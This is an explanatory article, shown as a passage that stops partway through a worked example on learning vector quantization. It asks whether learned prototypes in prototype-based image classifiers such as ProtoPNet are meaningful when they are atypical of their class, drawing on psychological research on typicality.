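# Whether learned prototypes in neural classifiers are meaningful when they are atypical of their class

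## How prototype-based classifiers work and why typicality matters

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes by comparing each input with a small set of learned cases, its prototypes. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model measures how closely parts of the photograph match the prototypes of each species, adds up the matches, and outputs the species with the highest total. The prototypes also serve as the explanation, because a user who wants to know why the output was "robin" can look at the robin pictures that the photograph matched. Most of the research concerns images, including 42 of the 53 papers surveyed in *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025).

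Researchers developed prototype-based classifiers as an alternative to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure tries to reconstruct why an opaque network gave its answer. Post-hoc procedures can produce several convincing but conflicting accounts of the same decision. A prototype-based classifier computes its answer by comparing the input with its prototypes, so much less has to be reconstructed.

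Some learned prototypes are poor examples of their class, although the word "prototype" suggests a good one. A bird classifier may learn a prototype that shows an odd-looking individual, a bird that could pass for another species, or a patch of foliage. How a user should interpret such a prototype is not obvious, and it depends a good deal on how the model computes its scores and where its prototypes come from.

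### Latent space

A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Comparing two such pictures pixel by pixel works badly because shifting a 3 sideways by two pixels changes many of the numbers along its strokes, although a reader still sees the same 3.

A neural network can learn a function that turns each picture's pixel values into another, usually shorter, list of numbers. This list gives the picture's position in the latent space, and the model treats two pictures as similar when their positions are close together. Training shapes the function, so it also determines which pictures are close. This makes latent distance far more useful for classification than pixel distance, but *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) points out that pictures close together in latent space don't necessarily look alike to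 a person.

### The autoencoder design

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first deep network of this kind. Its autoencoder consists of an encoder $f$, which compresses the 784 pixels of a digit into 40 latent numbers, and a decoder $g$, which turns 40 latent numbers back into a picture. The network also has $m$ prototype vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$, which are points in the 40-dimensional latent space. The digit model has 15 prototypes, which start at random positions and move during training.

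To classify a picture $x$, the network computes the squared distance from $f(x)$ to each prototype vector and then takes a weighted sum of the distances for each class $k$:

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\,\lVert f(x) - p_j \rVert^2$$

The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The weight between a prototype and its own class is negative, because a large distance should count against the class. In the simplest case, with one prototype per class and each of these weights set to −1, the model picks the class of the nearest prototype. In general, the network learns the weights, and every prototype has some effect on every class.

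Training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ is the usual penalty for wrong classifications (the cross-entropy), and $R$ measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the training pictures. The other two terms tie the prototypes to the $n$ training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2$$

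$R_1$ measures the distance from each prototype to its nearest training picture, so minimizing it pulls prototypes towards the data. $R_2$ measures the distance from each training picture to its nearest prototype, so minimizing it pulls the data towards prototypes and spreads the prototypes out so that each picture has one nearby.

Li and colleagues used rendered images of cars, classified by viewing angle, to test what each term does. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without $R_2$, some prototypes were nearly identical, and the set did not cover all of the data. With both terms, the network lost little accuracy. It scored 93.5% on the cars, against 94.2% for a comparable network without prototypes, and 99.22% on the digits, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network.

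Neither term uses class labels. The minimum in $R_1$ is taken over training pictures of every class, and a single nearby picture is enough to satisfy it, however unusual that picture may be. For example, one of the 15 digit prototypes looks like a 2 when decoded, but its weight for class 2 (−2.69) is weaker than its weights for classes 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14). Li and colleagues note that the picture would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 if two of its endpoints were joined, and they treat it as a prototype that the three classes share. Going by the weights alone, it is a prototype of 7, so the founding paper already contains a prototype that is a poor example of the class it counts for most. It still seems useful, because a picture far away from it is unlikely to be a 2, a 7 or an 8.

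### ProtoPNet

The decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) removed it in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images, whereas the earlier model compared whole images. A prototype that represents a region of an image is called a patch prototype. Most later designs build on ProtoPNet.

ProtoPNet first runs a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels through a convolutional network, which outputs a feature map: a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell holds a vector of $D$ numbers ($D$ is 128, 256 or 512). Each of these 49 vectors describes, at least roughly, one region of the photograph. How roughly is a matter of dispute. A prototype vector also has $D$ numbers, so the network can measure its squared distance to each of the 49 patch vectors. It converts every distance into a similarity:

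$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

When the patch vector $z$ is far from the prototype vector $p$, the fraction is close to 1 and the similarity is close to 0. As the distance shrinks, the similarity rises towards $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the result finite.

For each prototype the network then keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities and discards the rest. That one number expresses how strongly the part appears *somewhere* in the picture. In an example that Chen and colleagues give, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow gets 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of these maxima:

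$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\max_{z}\, s(z, p_j)$$

Each class has its own prototypes. The published experiments used ten per class, or 2,000 for a dataset of 200 bird species. At the start of training, the weight between a prototype and a class is 1 if the prototype belongs to that class and −0.5 otherwise.

### A robin, scored by hand

Suppose a bird classifier has three prototypes for the class "robin", each displayed as a picture. The first shows an adult robin from the side, with its red breast visible. The second shows a speckled juvenile that has not yet grown the red breast. The third shows a branch with no bird on it.

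To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a two-dimensional latent space and only three patch vectors from a new photograph of an adult robin on a branch: head (0.9, 0.8), belly (0.7, 0.3) and perch (0.1, 0.2). The model also has one prototype for another class, the head of a wren. Chen and colleagues' formula works with any small $\epsilon$; this example uses 0.0001.

The prototype vector of the adult is (0.9, 0.6). Its squared distance to the head patch is $(0.9-0.9)^2 + (0.8-0.6)^2 = 0.04$. The squared distances to the belly and perch patches are 0.13 and 0.80, so the head is the best match, and its similarity is $\log(1.04/0.0401) = 3.256$. The other rows are calculated the same way.

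| Prototype | Vector | Best-matching patch | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight for "robin" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult robin | (0.9, 0.6) | head | 0.04 | 3.256 | 1 | 3.256 |
| Juvenile robin | (0.5, 0.8) | head | 0.16 | 1.980 | 1 | 1.980 |
| Bare branch | (0.1, 0.1) | perch | 0.01 | 4.605 | 1 | 4.605 |
| Wren's head | (0.3, 0.9) | head | 0.37 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −0.654 |

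The robin score is 3.256 + 1.980 + 4.605 − 0.654 = 9.187. The photograph shows a robin, so a high score is correct, but the branch prototype contributes the most. If the bird is removed and only the perch patch remains, the adult and juvenile prototypes still contribute 0.811 and 1.072, because the patch is slightly similar to them. The branch prototype still contributes 4.605, and the wren prototype subtracts 0.530. The robin score is then 5.958, nearly two thirds of the original, although the picture contains no robin.

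### Where ProtoPNet's prototypes come from

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional network and the prototype vectors together, while the final weights stay at 1 and −0.5. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$, the cluster cost and the separation cost. With $P_{y_i}$ for the prototypes of the class to which training image $x_i$ belongs,

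$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z}\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2$$

where $z$ runs over the patch vectors of $x_i$. The cluster cost is low when every robin photograph has at least one patch close to at least one robin prototype. The separation cost has a minus sign, so it is low when all the patches of a robin photograph keep their distance from the prototypes of wrens and everything else. The formulas leave open which patch of the photograph does the matching. It could be a head or a wing, or it could be the perch.

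After this stage a prototype vector is a point in latent space that no actual image patch need occupy, and without a decoder there is no way to show it to anyone. The second stage, projection, solves that. It replaces each prototype vector with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j}\lVert z - p_j\rVert$$

Here $Z_j$ contains every patch vector of every training image of the class that prototype $j$ belongs to. From then on, the prototype vector is the latent vector of a real patch, so the program can display that patch. To outline the patch, the program enlarges the similarity grid to the size of the training photograph and draws the smallest rectangle containing the pixels with the top 5% of values.

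Moving the prototype vectors could make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, an image that the model classified correctly by a wide enough margin keeps its classification if projection moves the vectors only slightly. The theorem doesn't address whether the nearest patch is a good example of the class, and projection doesn't check this.

The third stage adjusts only the final weights. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own. The penalty pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this resembles no wren, so it may be a robin". If the wren's weight in the example fell to zero, the robin score would rise to 9.841, all of it from the three robin prototypes. The penalty only discourages off-class weights,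 although some summaries of ProtoPNet, including the one by Elhadri and colleagues, describe the final weights as constrained to be positive. On the bird dataset, the finished model's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes, and with some base networks it was slightly higher.

Both designs are now outdated. Some models from 2025 and 2026 attach prototypes to a large pretrained network and leave that network unchanged. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026), for example, fits a learned codebook of recurring patch vectors to both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Others do without projection, such as *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo et al., 2026), which fixes the prototype vectors in advance and trains the network to fit them. The overall plan has changed less than the parts, and ProtoQuant still takes a maximum over patches and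 then a weighted sum.

### Three things with one name

Li and colleagues describe the word "prototype" as "overloaded", and much of the confusion over odd prototypes comes from this. The word refers to at least three different things.

In psychology, a prototype is a summary of a category, or its best example. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that people consider members of a category most prototypical when they share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of other categories. They had participants list attributes for members of everyday categories and found high correlations between how much these attributes overlapped and earlier ratings of how prototypical each member was. The robin is a common example in this literature. A Macmillan psychology textbook gives it as the bird that comes to mind first, with penguins and ostriches further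 down the list. The robin is therefore a typical bird, but for a classifier with a class "robin", what matters is which individual robins, or which pictures of them, are typical of robins.

The second is the prototype vector, the point in latent space with which the model compares its inputs. It is the only one of the three used in the calculation. Because it is a list of numbers, nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is typical of anything.

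The third is the displayed prototype, the picture that a user sees. In the autoencoder design, the decoder renders this picture from the prototype vector, and it may not depict any particular object. For example, the decoded cars in Li and colleagues' work all had the same "average" colour. In ProtoPNet, the picture is a rectangle cut from a training photograph.

In the best case the three agree. The adult robin seen from the side is close to what most people would pick as a good example of a robin, the vector behind it responds to similar-looking robins, and the picture shows what the vector responds to. Writers in the field often take this agreement for granted. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) describes the prototypes of these networks as training patches "identified as prototypical of their respective classes". Elhadri and colleagues say people regard ProtoPNet as interpretable partly because its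 prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. But no step of training checks whether a patch is prototypical in the psychologist's sense. Projection picks the patch nearest to wherever the first stage of training left the vector.

Li and colleagues claim that their prototypes should together represent the whole of the data. This does not require each prototype to be typical of its class. For example, a set of robin pictures that includes a juvenile represents robins better than a set of only adults, even though the juvenile alone is a poor example of what most people mean by a robin.

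The branch is a realistic example. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes had nearest training patches from a mixture of classes, that these prototypes usually showed background, and that an automatic step could prune them. Such a step should remove a branch prototype if similar branches appear behind many species. But if mostly robins sat on such branches in the training photographs, the nearest patches would mostly come from robin photographs and the prototype would probably survive. The problem persists in newer networks. Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification*, build their prototypes from image regions that a filter marks as foreground, but concede that prototypes of habitat remain possible.

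Typicality matters because a user can draw two different conclusions from a displayed prototype. One is about the model, that it gave this photograph a high score because something in it matched the prototype. The other is about the class, that robins look like this. Both conclusions are roughly right for the adult robin. The juvenile is a real robin and may be the reason the model recognises young birds at all, but a user who took it as a guide to robins in general would look for the wrong bird. The branch gives no information about robins themselves, but it is the only one of the three pictures that would help a user understand why an empty branch scored 5.958.

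A prototype can therefore be a poor example of its class and still help explain the model. But an atypical prototype may also reveal little about the model, because the image displayed may not show what the prototype's vector responds to. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what makes something a poor example. The juvenile robin could count as one by three measures, which can disagree: few robin photographs look like it, people would rate it as atypical, or it resembles young birds of other species.

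## What it means for an example to be typical of its class

Typicality is the degree to which something is a good example of its class. Psychologists have measured it since the 1970s, mostly by asking people. *Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018) describes three common procedures. In the first, participants rate how good an example each item is, often on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second, they name as many members of a class as they can, and typical members come up earlier and more often. In the third, they list the features of the class, and the experimenter counts how many each member has. Naming order and feature counts both predict the ratings.

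Much of this work compares kinds of things, such as robins and penguins. Rosch and Mervis also compared individual members of a single kind, which is closer to the comparison needed for a classifier's prototypes. They used pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. For each category, two judges picked the best and worst examples they could find, then 13 more pictures spaced roughly evenly between them in quality as examples. Thirty-two students rated the pictures from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). The students were told that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which they would rather own.

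### Shared attributes

Other students listed the attributes that they saw in each picture, and Rosch and Mervis used the lists to calculate a family-resemblance score. If $A_i$ is the set of attributes of picture $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of pictures in the category that have attribute $a$, the score is

$$F(i) = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a$$

A picture scores high when many other pictures share its attributes. The rank correlation between this score and rated typicality was 0.94 for cars, between 0.81 and 0.88 for trucks, airplanes, chairs and tables, and 0.69 for lamps. These correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the judges had picked pictures that ranged evenly from good examples to bad ones. A random sample of car photographs would contain fewer extremes.

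A correlation also does not show whether shared attributes cause the high ratings, so Rosch and Mervis tested this with invented categories of letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. A string's score is the sum, over its letters, of the number of strings in the category that contain each letter. JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while PHMQB, near the middle of the series, scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. No letter occurs in all six strings. Students saw the strings with their letters scrambled and learned to tell them from a second set that shared no letters with the first. They averaged 2.8 errors on the two middle strings and 5.5 on the two outermost ones. After practice they also recognised the middle strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692) and ranked them as better examples.

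To test the effect of rival categories, Rosch and Mervis used six strings with identical family-resemblance scores, so none was a better example based on its own category alone. The strings differed only in how many of their five symbols also appeared in the rival set, from none to all five. Typicality averaged 5.3 for the strings with the least overlap and 1.8 for those with the most. An item's typicality therefore depends partly on the categories people are trying to distinguish it from.

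Dieciuc and Folstein illustrate the two effects with a hairless rabbit and a platypus. The rabbit is an atypical mammal because it lacks hair, which most mammals have. The platypus is atypical because it has a bill and webbed feet, which are common in other kinds of animals. A juvenile robin is atypical of its class for both reasons.

Rosch and Mervis counted the attributes shared by the five most typical members of a category, and those shared by the five least typical. For vehicles the counts were 36 and 2, and for fruit they were 16 and 0. People who heard about the research often insisted that all members of such categories must share many attributes, even when they couldn't name any. Rosch and Mervis suggest that these people were thinking of the best examples, which do share many. A classifier that displayed only typical cases could give its users the same false impression that the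 class is uniform.

### The mean, the exemplars and the axis

A neural network has no list of attributes such as "has four wheels", so attribute-based accounts of typicality are awkward to apply to it. It does have a latent space, and several psychological accounts of typicality treat items as points in a space. Below, $x_i$ is the position of item $i$, and $A$ is a class with $n$ members.

The oldest account compares an item with the class average. Its usual source is Posner and Keele's *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968). Psychology Software Tools, a company that distributes a version of the experiment, reprints the start of the abstract, which recalls an earlier finding: people can learn to classify distorted versions of a pattern even if they have never seen the undistorted original. A natural explanation is that learners form an average of what they see and compare new patterns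 with it. On this account, typicality is similarity to the class mean $\bar{x}_A$:

$$T_{\text{mean}}(i) = \exp\big(-c\,\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_A \rVert\big)$$

The constant $c$ controls how quickly similarity falls off with distance.

Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people store individual cases and form no average. An exemplar is one such stored or observed member of a class. Nosofsky developed the idea in the 1980s into the generalized context model, and Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2008), in *Modeling Typicality*, describe how it predicts typicality. The model adds up an item's similarity to every member of the class:

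$$T_{\text{ex}}(i) = \sum_{j \in A} \exp\big(-c\,\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\big)$$

The full version also weights each dimension by how much attention people pay to it. The sum includes the item's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and so doesn't affect the ranking.

A third option is to ask how far an item lies from a rival class $B$. If $w$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the mean of $B$ towards the mean of $A$, the item's position along this axis, measured from the midpoint between the two means, is

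$$T_{\text{axis}}(i) = w \cdot \Big( x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{x}_A + \bar{x}_B) \Big)$$

Under this formula, the most typical member is the one furthest out on the class's side. Being close to other members does not make it more typical.

The debate between the mean and exemplar accounts has run for decades. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) reviews it and repeats a well-known example in favour of exemplars. Watermelons vary more in size than basketballs, so a sphere halfway in size between the average watermelon and the average basketball is more likely to be a watermelon. Someone who remembered only the two averages could not know this. Critics of the exemplar account find it implausible that people store everything they encounter and consult all of it for each decision. They also point out that much of the experimental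 support comes from tiny artificial categories, including one set of nine training items that more than 30 experiments used. What people store matters less for judging a classifier's prototypes, because a researcher can calculate summed similarity over the training images whether or not the network, or a person, stores them.

The two formulas are also closer than the debate suggests. For squared distances,

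$$\sum_{j \in A} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = n\,\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_A \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in A} \lVert x_j - \bar{x}_A \rVert^2$$

and the last term is the same for every item. Adding up squared distances to all the exemplars therefore ranks items exactly as distance to the mean does. What separates the accounts is the exponential, which makes distant members count for almost nothing. An item can then score well by having a few close neighbours, even if most of its class is far away. (The family-resemblance score can't separate the accounts either, because it equals the number of attributes that an item shares with each member, added up over all members, and this also depends only on the category's average attributes.)

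### Six robins and three wrens

A small example shows how far the accounts can diverge. Suppose the latent space has a single dimension that roughly tracks the redness of the breast. Three wrens lie at 0, 0.5 and 1. The class "robin" has two clusters: juveniles at 2 and 3, and adults at 8, 9 and 10. There is also one moulting bird at 6, halfway through growing its red feathers. The mean of the robins is 38/6 = 6.33, the mean of the wrens is 0.5, and the midpoint between the two is 3.42. With $c = 1$, the three accounts give these results:

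| Robin | Position | Distance to class mean | Summed similarity to robins | Position along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paler juvenile | 2 | 4.33 | 1.390 | −1.42 |
| Darker juvenile | 3 | 3.33 | 1.428 | −0.42 |
| Moulting bird | 6 | 0.33 | 1.272 | 2.58 |
| Pale adult | 8 | 1.67 | 1.648 | 4.58 |
| Middling adult | 9 | 2.67 | 1.789 | 5.58 |
| Reddest adult | 10 | 3.67 | 1.523 | 6.58 |

On the first account, the moulting bird is the most typical robin because it is closest to the mean. By summed similarity, it is the least typical because it has no close neighbours, and the middling adult is the most typical. Measured along the axis, the reddest adult is the most typical. A birdwatcher would probably choose one of the adults, and it seems unlikely that anyone would choose the moulting bird.

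The most typical example by summed similarity also depends on the constant $c$. With $c = 0.1$, similarity falls off more slowly with distance, so the juveniles have more influence and the highest sum belongs to the adult at 8 instead of the adult at 9. A claim that a prototype is "typical by summed similarity" is therefore incomplete without the value of $c$.

Both juveniles have negative positions on the axis, so a classifier that compared each bird only with the two class means would classify them as wrens. The exemplar account correctly classifies them as robins, because their similarities to the stored robins are 1.390 and 1.428, compared with 0.726 and 0.267 to the stored wrens. However, the paler juvenile is classified correctly only because it matches its own stored copy.

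### Which account fits people's ratings

Voorspoels and colleagues compared the accounts on 11 categories, including birds, insects, tools and vehicles. For each category, 28 people had rated how typical 20 to 33 members were on a scale from 1 to 20. The researchers used separate judgements about features to build one space for all 129 animals and another for all 166 artefacts, each in versions with two to ten dimensions. Summed similarity predicted the ratings better than similarity to the mean did, with few exceptions.

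They then tried a "flying" prototype, a model Ameel and Storms introduced in 2006. Like the mean account, it represents the category by a single point, but that point can be anywhere in the space and is chosen so that distance from it best matches the ratings. With three or more dimensions, the flying prototype beat both other models in every category. For most categories, the best point was shifted from the category's mean in the direction away from the other categories, as Ameel and Storms had also found. Psychologists call such a point a caricature because it exaggerates what sets the category apart.

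The comparison is somewhat biased towards the flying prototype. All three models had the same number of free parameters, but the flying prototype used them to place the point that defines typicality, and the researchers fitted each model to the same ratings they used to test it. In ten dimensions, placing the point takes ten parameters, fitted to the ratings of as few as 20 members. The direction in which the point moved is better evidence than how well the model fit, because flexibility alone wouldn't move the point away from the rivals in one category after another. However, Voorspoels and colleagues examined the direction only in the two-dimensional versions, where the model's advantage was less consistent.

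Another of Rosch and Mervis's results seems to conflict with this. They asked students to rate the similarity of all pairs of items within a category and built a space from the ratings. The items with the highest family resemblance lay closest to the centre, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. But each space contained only one category, so an item's position could not reflect its distance from other categories. The two results are largely compatible if typical members are central when people consider a category on its own and shift outwards when they consider it alongside others. A classifier is always in the second situation because its task is to separate classes.

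Typicality can also depend on things that an item's position in such a space doesn't capture. Barsalou (1985) studied categories that people form around a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best examples of these categories are close to an ideal, which may be an extreme value that few or no members reach. The ideal diet food, for instance, has no calories, unlike the average one. Barsalou also considered how often people encounter an item as a member of the category. Ideals matter in other kinds of categories too. Voorspoels and colleagues cite a study in which tree experts' typicality ratings followed a tree's height and weediness more closely than its similarity to the average tree.

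If goals affect typicality, it may not be stable enough to measure. Dieciuc and Folstein review evidence on both sides. In one experiment, participants who adopted another person's perspective changed their judgements about what was ideal but not about what was typical. Other researchers found that context completely changed the typicality order. Dieciuc and Folstein respond by distinguishing two kinds of typicality. Structural typicality reflects the features that regularly occur together in a person's experience, and it changes slowly. Functional typicality is how well an item suits the present task. Trees normally have more in common with bushes than with cars, but not for someone who needs something heavy to tie a rope to. Similarly, the juvenile may be a poor robin for the cover of a field guide and a very good one for a page on birds that beginners misidentify. Anyone who collects ratings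 of prototypes therefore has to tell the raters which kind of typicality to judge.

### Odd numbers

Ratings of this kind are easy to over-interpret, because people also give graded ratings to categories with exact definitions, such as odd numbers. Most readers will probably feel that 3 is a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are fully odd. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) raised this objection in *What some concepts might not be*. Some researchers, including Rosch, had taken graded ratings as a sign that the categories themselves have no sharp boundaries and that people represent them by their best examples.

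If people who know and use the rule for odd numbers still rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, then graded ratings alone can't show how a category is represented. The ratings may reflect how familiar an item is or how quickly it comes to mind. They are compatible with a definition as well as with a prototype. This doesn't mean that furniture has a hidden definition, and Rosch and Mervis's attribute lists suggest that it has none.

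A person can rate a juvenile robin as a poor example of a robin and still be certain that it is one, so low typicality is not evidence that a label is doubtful. A network whose typicality scores correlate with human ratings may still represent the class differently than people do, because the ratings don't establish how people represent it.

### The empty centre

The moulting robin was an odd choice of best example because few members of a two-cluster class lie near its mean. In a space with many dimensions, few members lie near the mean even when the class forms a single, perfectly regular cluster.

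Suppose that the members of a class vary independently in $D$ directions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. The expected squared distance from a member to the mean $\mu$ is the sum of $D$ variances:

$$E\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert^2 = D\sigma^2$$

If the members of a class are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ independent dimensions, they typically lie roughly $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean. In one dimension, about two thirds of them are within $\sigma$ of it. In 512 dimensions, the size of the largest patch vectors in ProtoPNet, the usual distance is about $22.6\sigma$ and varies by only about $0.7\sigma$ from one member to the next. Even the closest of 1,000 members would be about $20\sigma$ away. Unlike the mean, each member is unusual in some direction.

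The same holds for attributes. If a class has 20 independent attributes and each occurs in 80% of its members, only 1.2% of members have all 20, even though that combination might seem like the best example of the class. With 100 such attributes, the share that has all of them is about two in ten billion.

The directions in a real latent space are not independent, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than the number of components in the vector, and for some classes it may be much smaller. The calculation is still a reason for caution about projection, the step in which ProtoPNet replaces a prototype vector with the nearest real patch. Even if training had left the vector exactly at the centre of its class, the nearest patch might be barely closer to it than hundreds of others. The displayed prototype would then be a more or less arbitrary member of the class, with its own peculiarities.

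Summed similarity has a related problem. Two members of the 512-dimensional class are usually about $32\sigma$ apart, and $\exp(-32)$ is around $10^{-14}$. Unless the researcher makes $c$ much smaller, each member has almost no similarity to any other, and all members get nearly the same score.

### What a linear network learns

So far, typicality has been something a researcher calculates from a finished space. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, show how a version of it can arise from training. They study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a weight matrix. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties, such as being able to fly. Such a network is simple enough that the equations describing its learning can be solved exactly.

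The solution breaks the network's knowledge down into separate distinctions, for example between animals and plants or between birds and fish. For each distinction $\alpha$, every item $i$ has a position $v_i^\alpha$ along an axis, and the properties have a list of weights $u^\alpha$. If $o^i$ is the list of properties of item $i$, $P$ is the number of training examples and $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the distinction, then

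$$v_i^\alpha = \frac{1}{P s_\alpha}\; u^\alpha \cdot o^i \qquad\qquad u^\alpha = \frac{1}{P s_\alpha} \sum_i v_i^\alpha\, o^i$$

Saxe and colleagues treat $v_i^\alpha$ as the typicality of item $i$ and $u^\alpha$ as the prototype of category $\alpha$. An item is typical to the extent that its properties match the prototype, and the prototype is an average of all the items, weighted by their typicality. On the bird–fish axis, the most typical birds lie at one end, the most typical fish lie at the other, and a rose lies near zero because it is neither.

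Each equation depends on the other, which looks circular. Other definitions avoid this circularity by fixing one of the two quantities in advance. For example, *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning* (Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021) measures an image's typicality by its weighted distance from a class mean, but computes that mean from typical members only, so those members have to be chosen first. In the linear network, the statistics of the training data determine both quantities together.

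The word "average" is a little misleading here, because the weights can be negative. Two of the animals in Saxe and colleagues' example are a canary, which can move and fly, and a salmon, which can move and swim. They have equal and opposite positions on the bird–fish axis, so a sum over just these two subtracts the salmon from the canary. In the resulting bird prototype, flying has a positive weight, swimming has a negative one, and moving cancels out, although both animals can move. The prototype describes how birds differ from fish, so it is closer to a caricature than to an average bird.

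It is uncertain how much of this carries over to prototype-based classifiers. The proof assumes a linear network, small initial weights, slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. The network also learns to predict lists of properties, whereas a bird classifier learns labels, and its "prototype" is a pattern in the weights with no displayed picture. Still, in this case ordinary gradient descent produces something that deserves to be called a prototype without being set up to find good examples, and that prototype is contrastive.

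### Kinds of atypical prototype

An atypical prototype is a learned prototype whose displayed case is a poor example of its class by some stated measure. Because the measures disagree, cases can be called atypical for quite different reasons.

The juvenile robins are a rare subgroup. They are correctly labelled and resemble one another, but they are far from the class mean because most of the class looks different. Their summed similarity depends on how many there are, because in a dataset with hundreds of juveniles, each would have many close neighbours.

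A boundary case lies close to a rival class, as the platypus does. The paler juvenile is also a boundary case, because it is nearer to the reddest wren than to any adult robin. Boundary cases can be very useful for classification. Zubek and Kuncheva describe condensing, a family of older methods that shrink a dataset while ensuring that every training item can still be labelled correctly from its nearest remaining case. These methods tend to keep items near the boundary. In the example above, one wren and one robin are enough to label all nine birds correctly, but only if the robin is one of the juveniles.

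The reddest adult is an exaggerated case. It is further from the class mean than the darker juvenile, so it could count as the worse example of the two under a distance measure. But people might well rate it as one of the best robins in the set, if Ameel and Storms's result applies to photographs of a single species. Calling such a prototype atypical without naming the measure would be misleading.

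Some displayed cases don't belong to the class at all. They may be mislabelled, like a wren filed under "robin", or foreign, like a patch of bare branch. Automatic cleaning finds many such items but has trouble telling them from unusual genuine members. Zubek and Kuncheva describe a 1972 editing rule that deletes every item whose nearest neighbours mostly carry a different label. With three neighbours, the rule deletes both juveniles from the example and keeps the other seven birds.

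Measures that use the network's own latent space cannot detect the last kind of atypicality. A photograph may lie in the middle of its class in that space, with many close neighbours and far from every other class, and people may still rate it as a poor example. For instance, if most robins in the training data sit among leaves, the network may place a picture that is nearly all leaves at the centre of the class. Finding such prototypes requires asking people to rate them.

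## Why training for accuracy does not make prototypes typical

Researchers knew before ProtoPNet that a prototype could help a model classify accurately and still be a poor example of its class. They learned this from learning vector quantization (LVQ), a family of methods that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1988. An LVQ classifier keeps a few labelled prototype vectors and gives each input the label of the nearest one. The simplest versions have no encoder, so the prototypes lie in the same space as the data, and researchers can easily check whether a prototype lies among the members of its class.

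Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, describe a trade-off between generative and discriminative prototypes, citing Hammer and colleagues (2014). A generative prototype is typical of the data and lies inside its class's cloud of points. A discriminative prototype can lie outside that cloud and separate the classes better than it would from inside. Saralajew and colleagues warn that class-typical prototypes can disappear when a network learns its encoder and prototypes together, and that this also happens in plain LVQ.

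### How a prototype leaves its class

Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe LVQ2.1, the most popular of Kohonen's early variants. For a training item $x$, it moves the nearest prototype of the correct class, $w^+$, towards the item and the nearest prototype of a wrong class, $w^-$, away from it:

$$w^+ \leftarrow w^+ + \eta\,(x - w^+) \qquad\qquad w^- \leftarrow w^- - \eta\,(x - w^-)$$

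The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. The update happens only if $x$ is close to the boundary between the two prototypes. With a common setting, the distance from $x$ to the nearer prototype must be more than two thirds of its distance to the farther one.

We can apply this rule to the nine birds from the one-dimensional example, where the wrens are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the robins are at 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Suppose the wren prototype starts at 0.5, the mean of the wrens, the robin prototype starts at 4, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The paler juvenile, at 2, is closer to the wren prototype, so the model misclassifies it. It is the only bird close enough to the boundary to cause an update.

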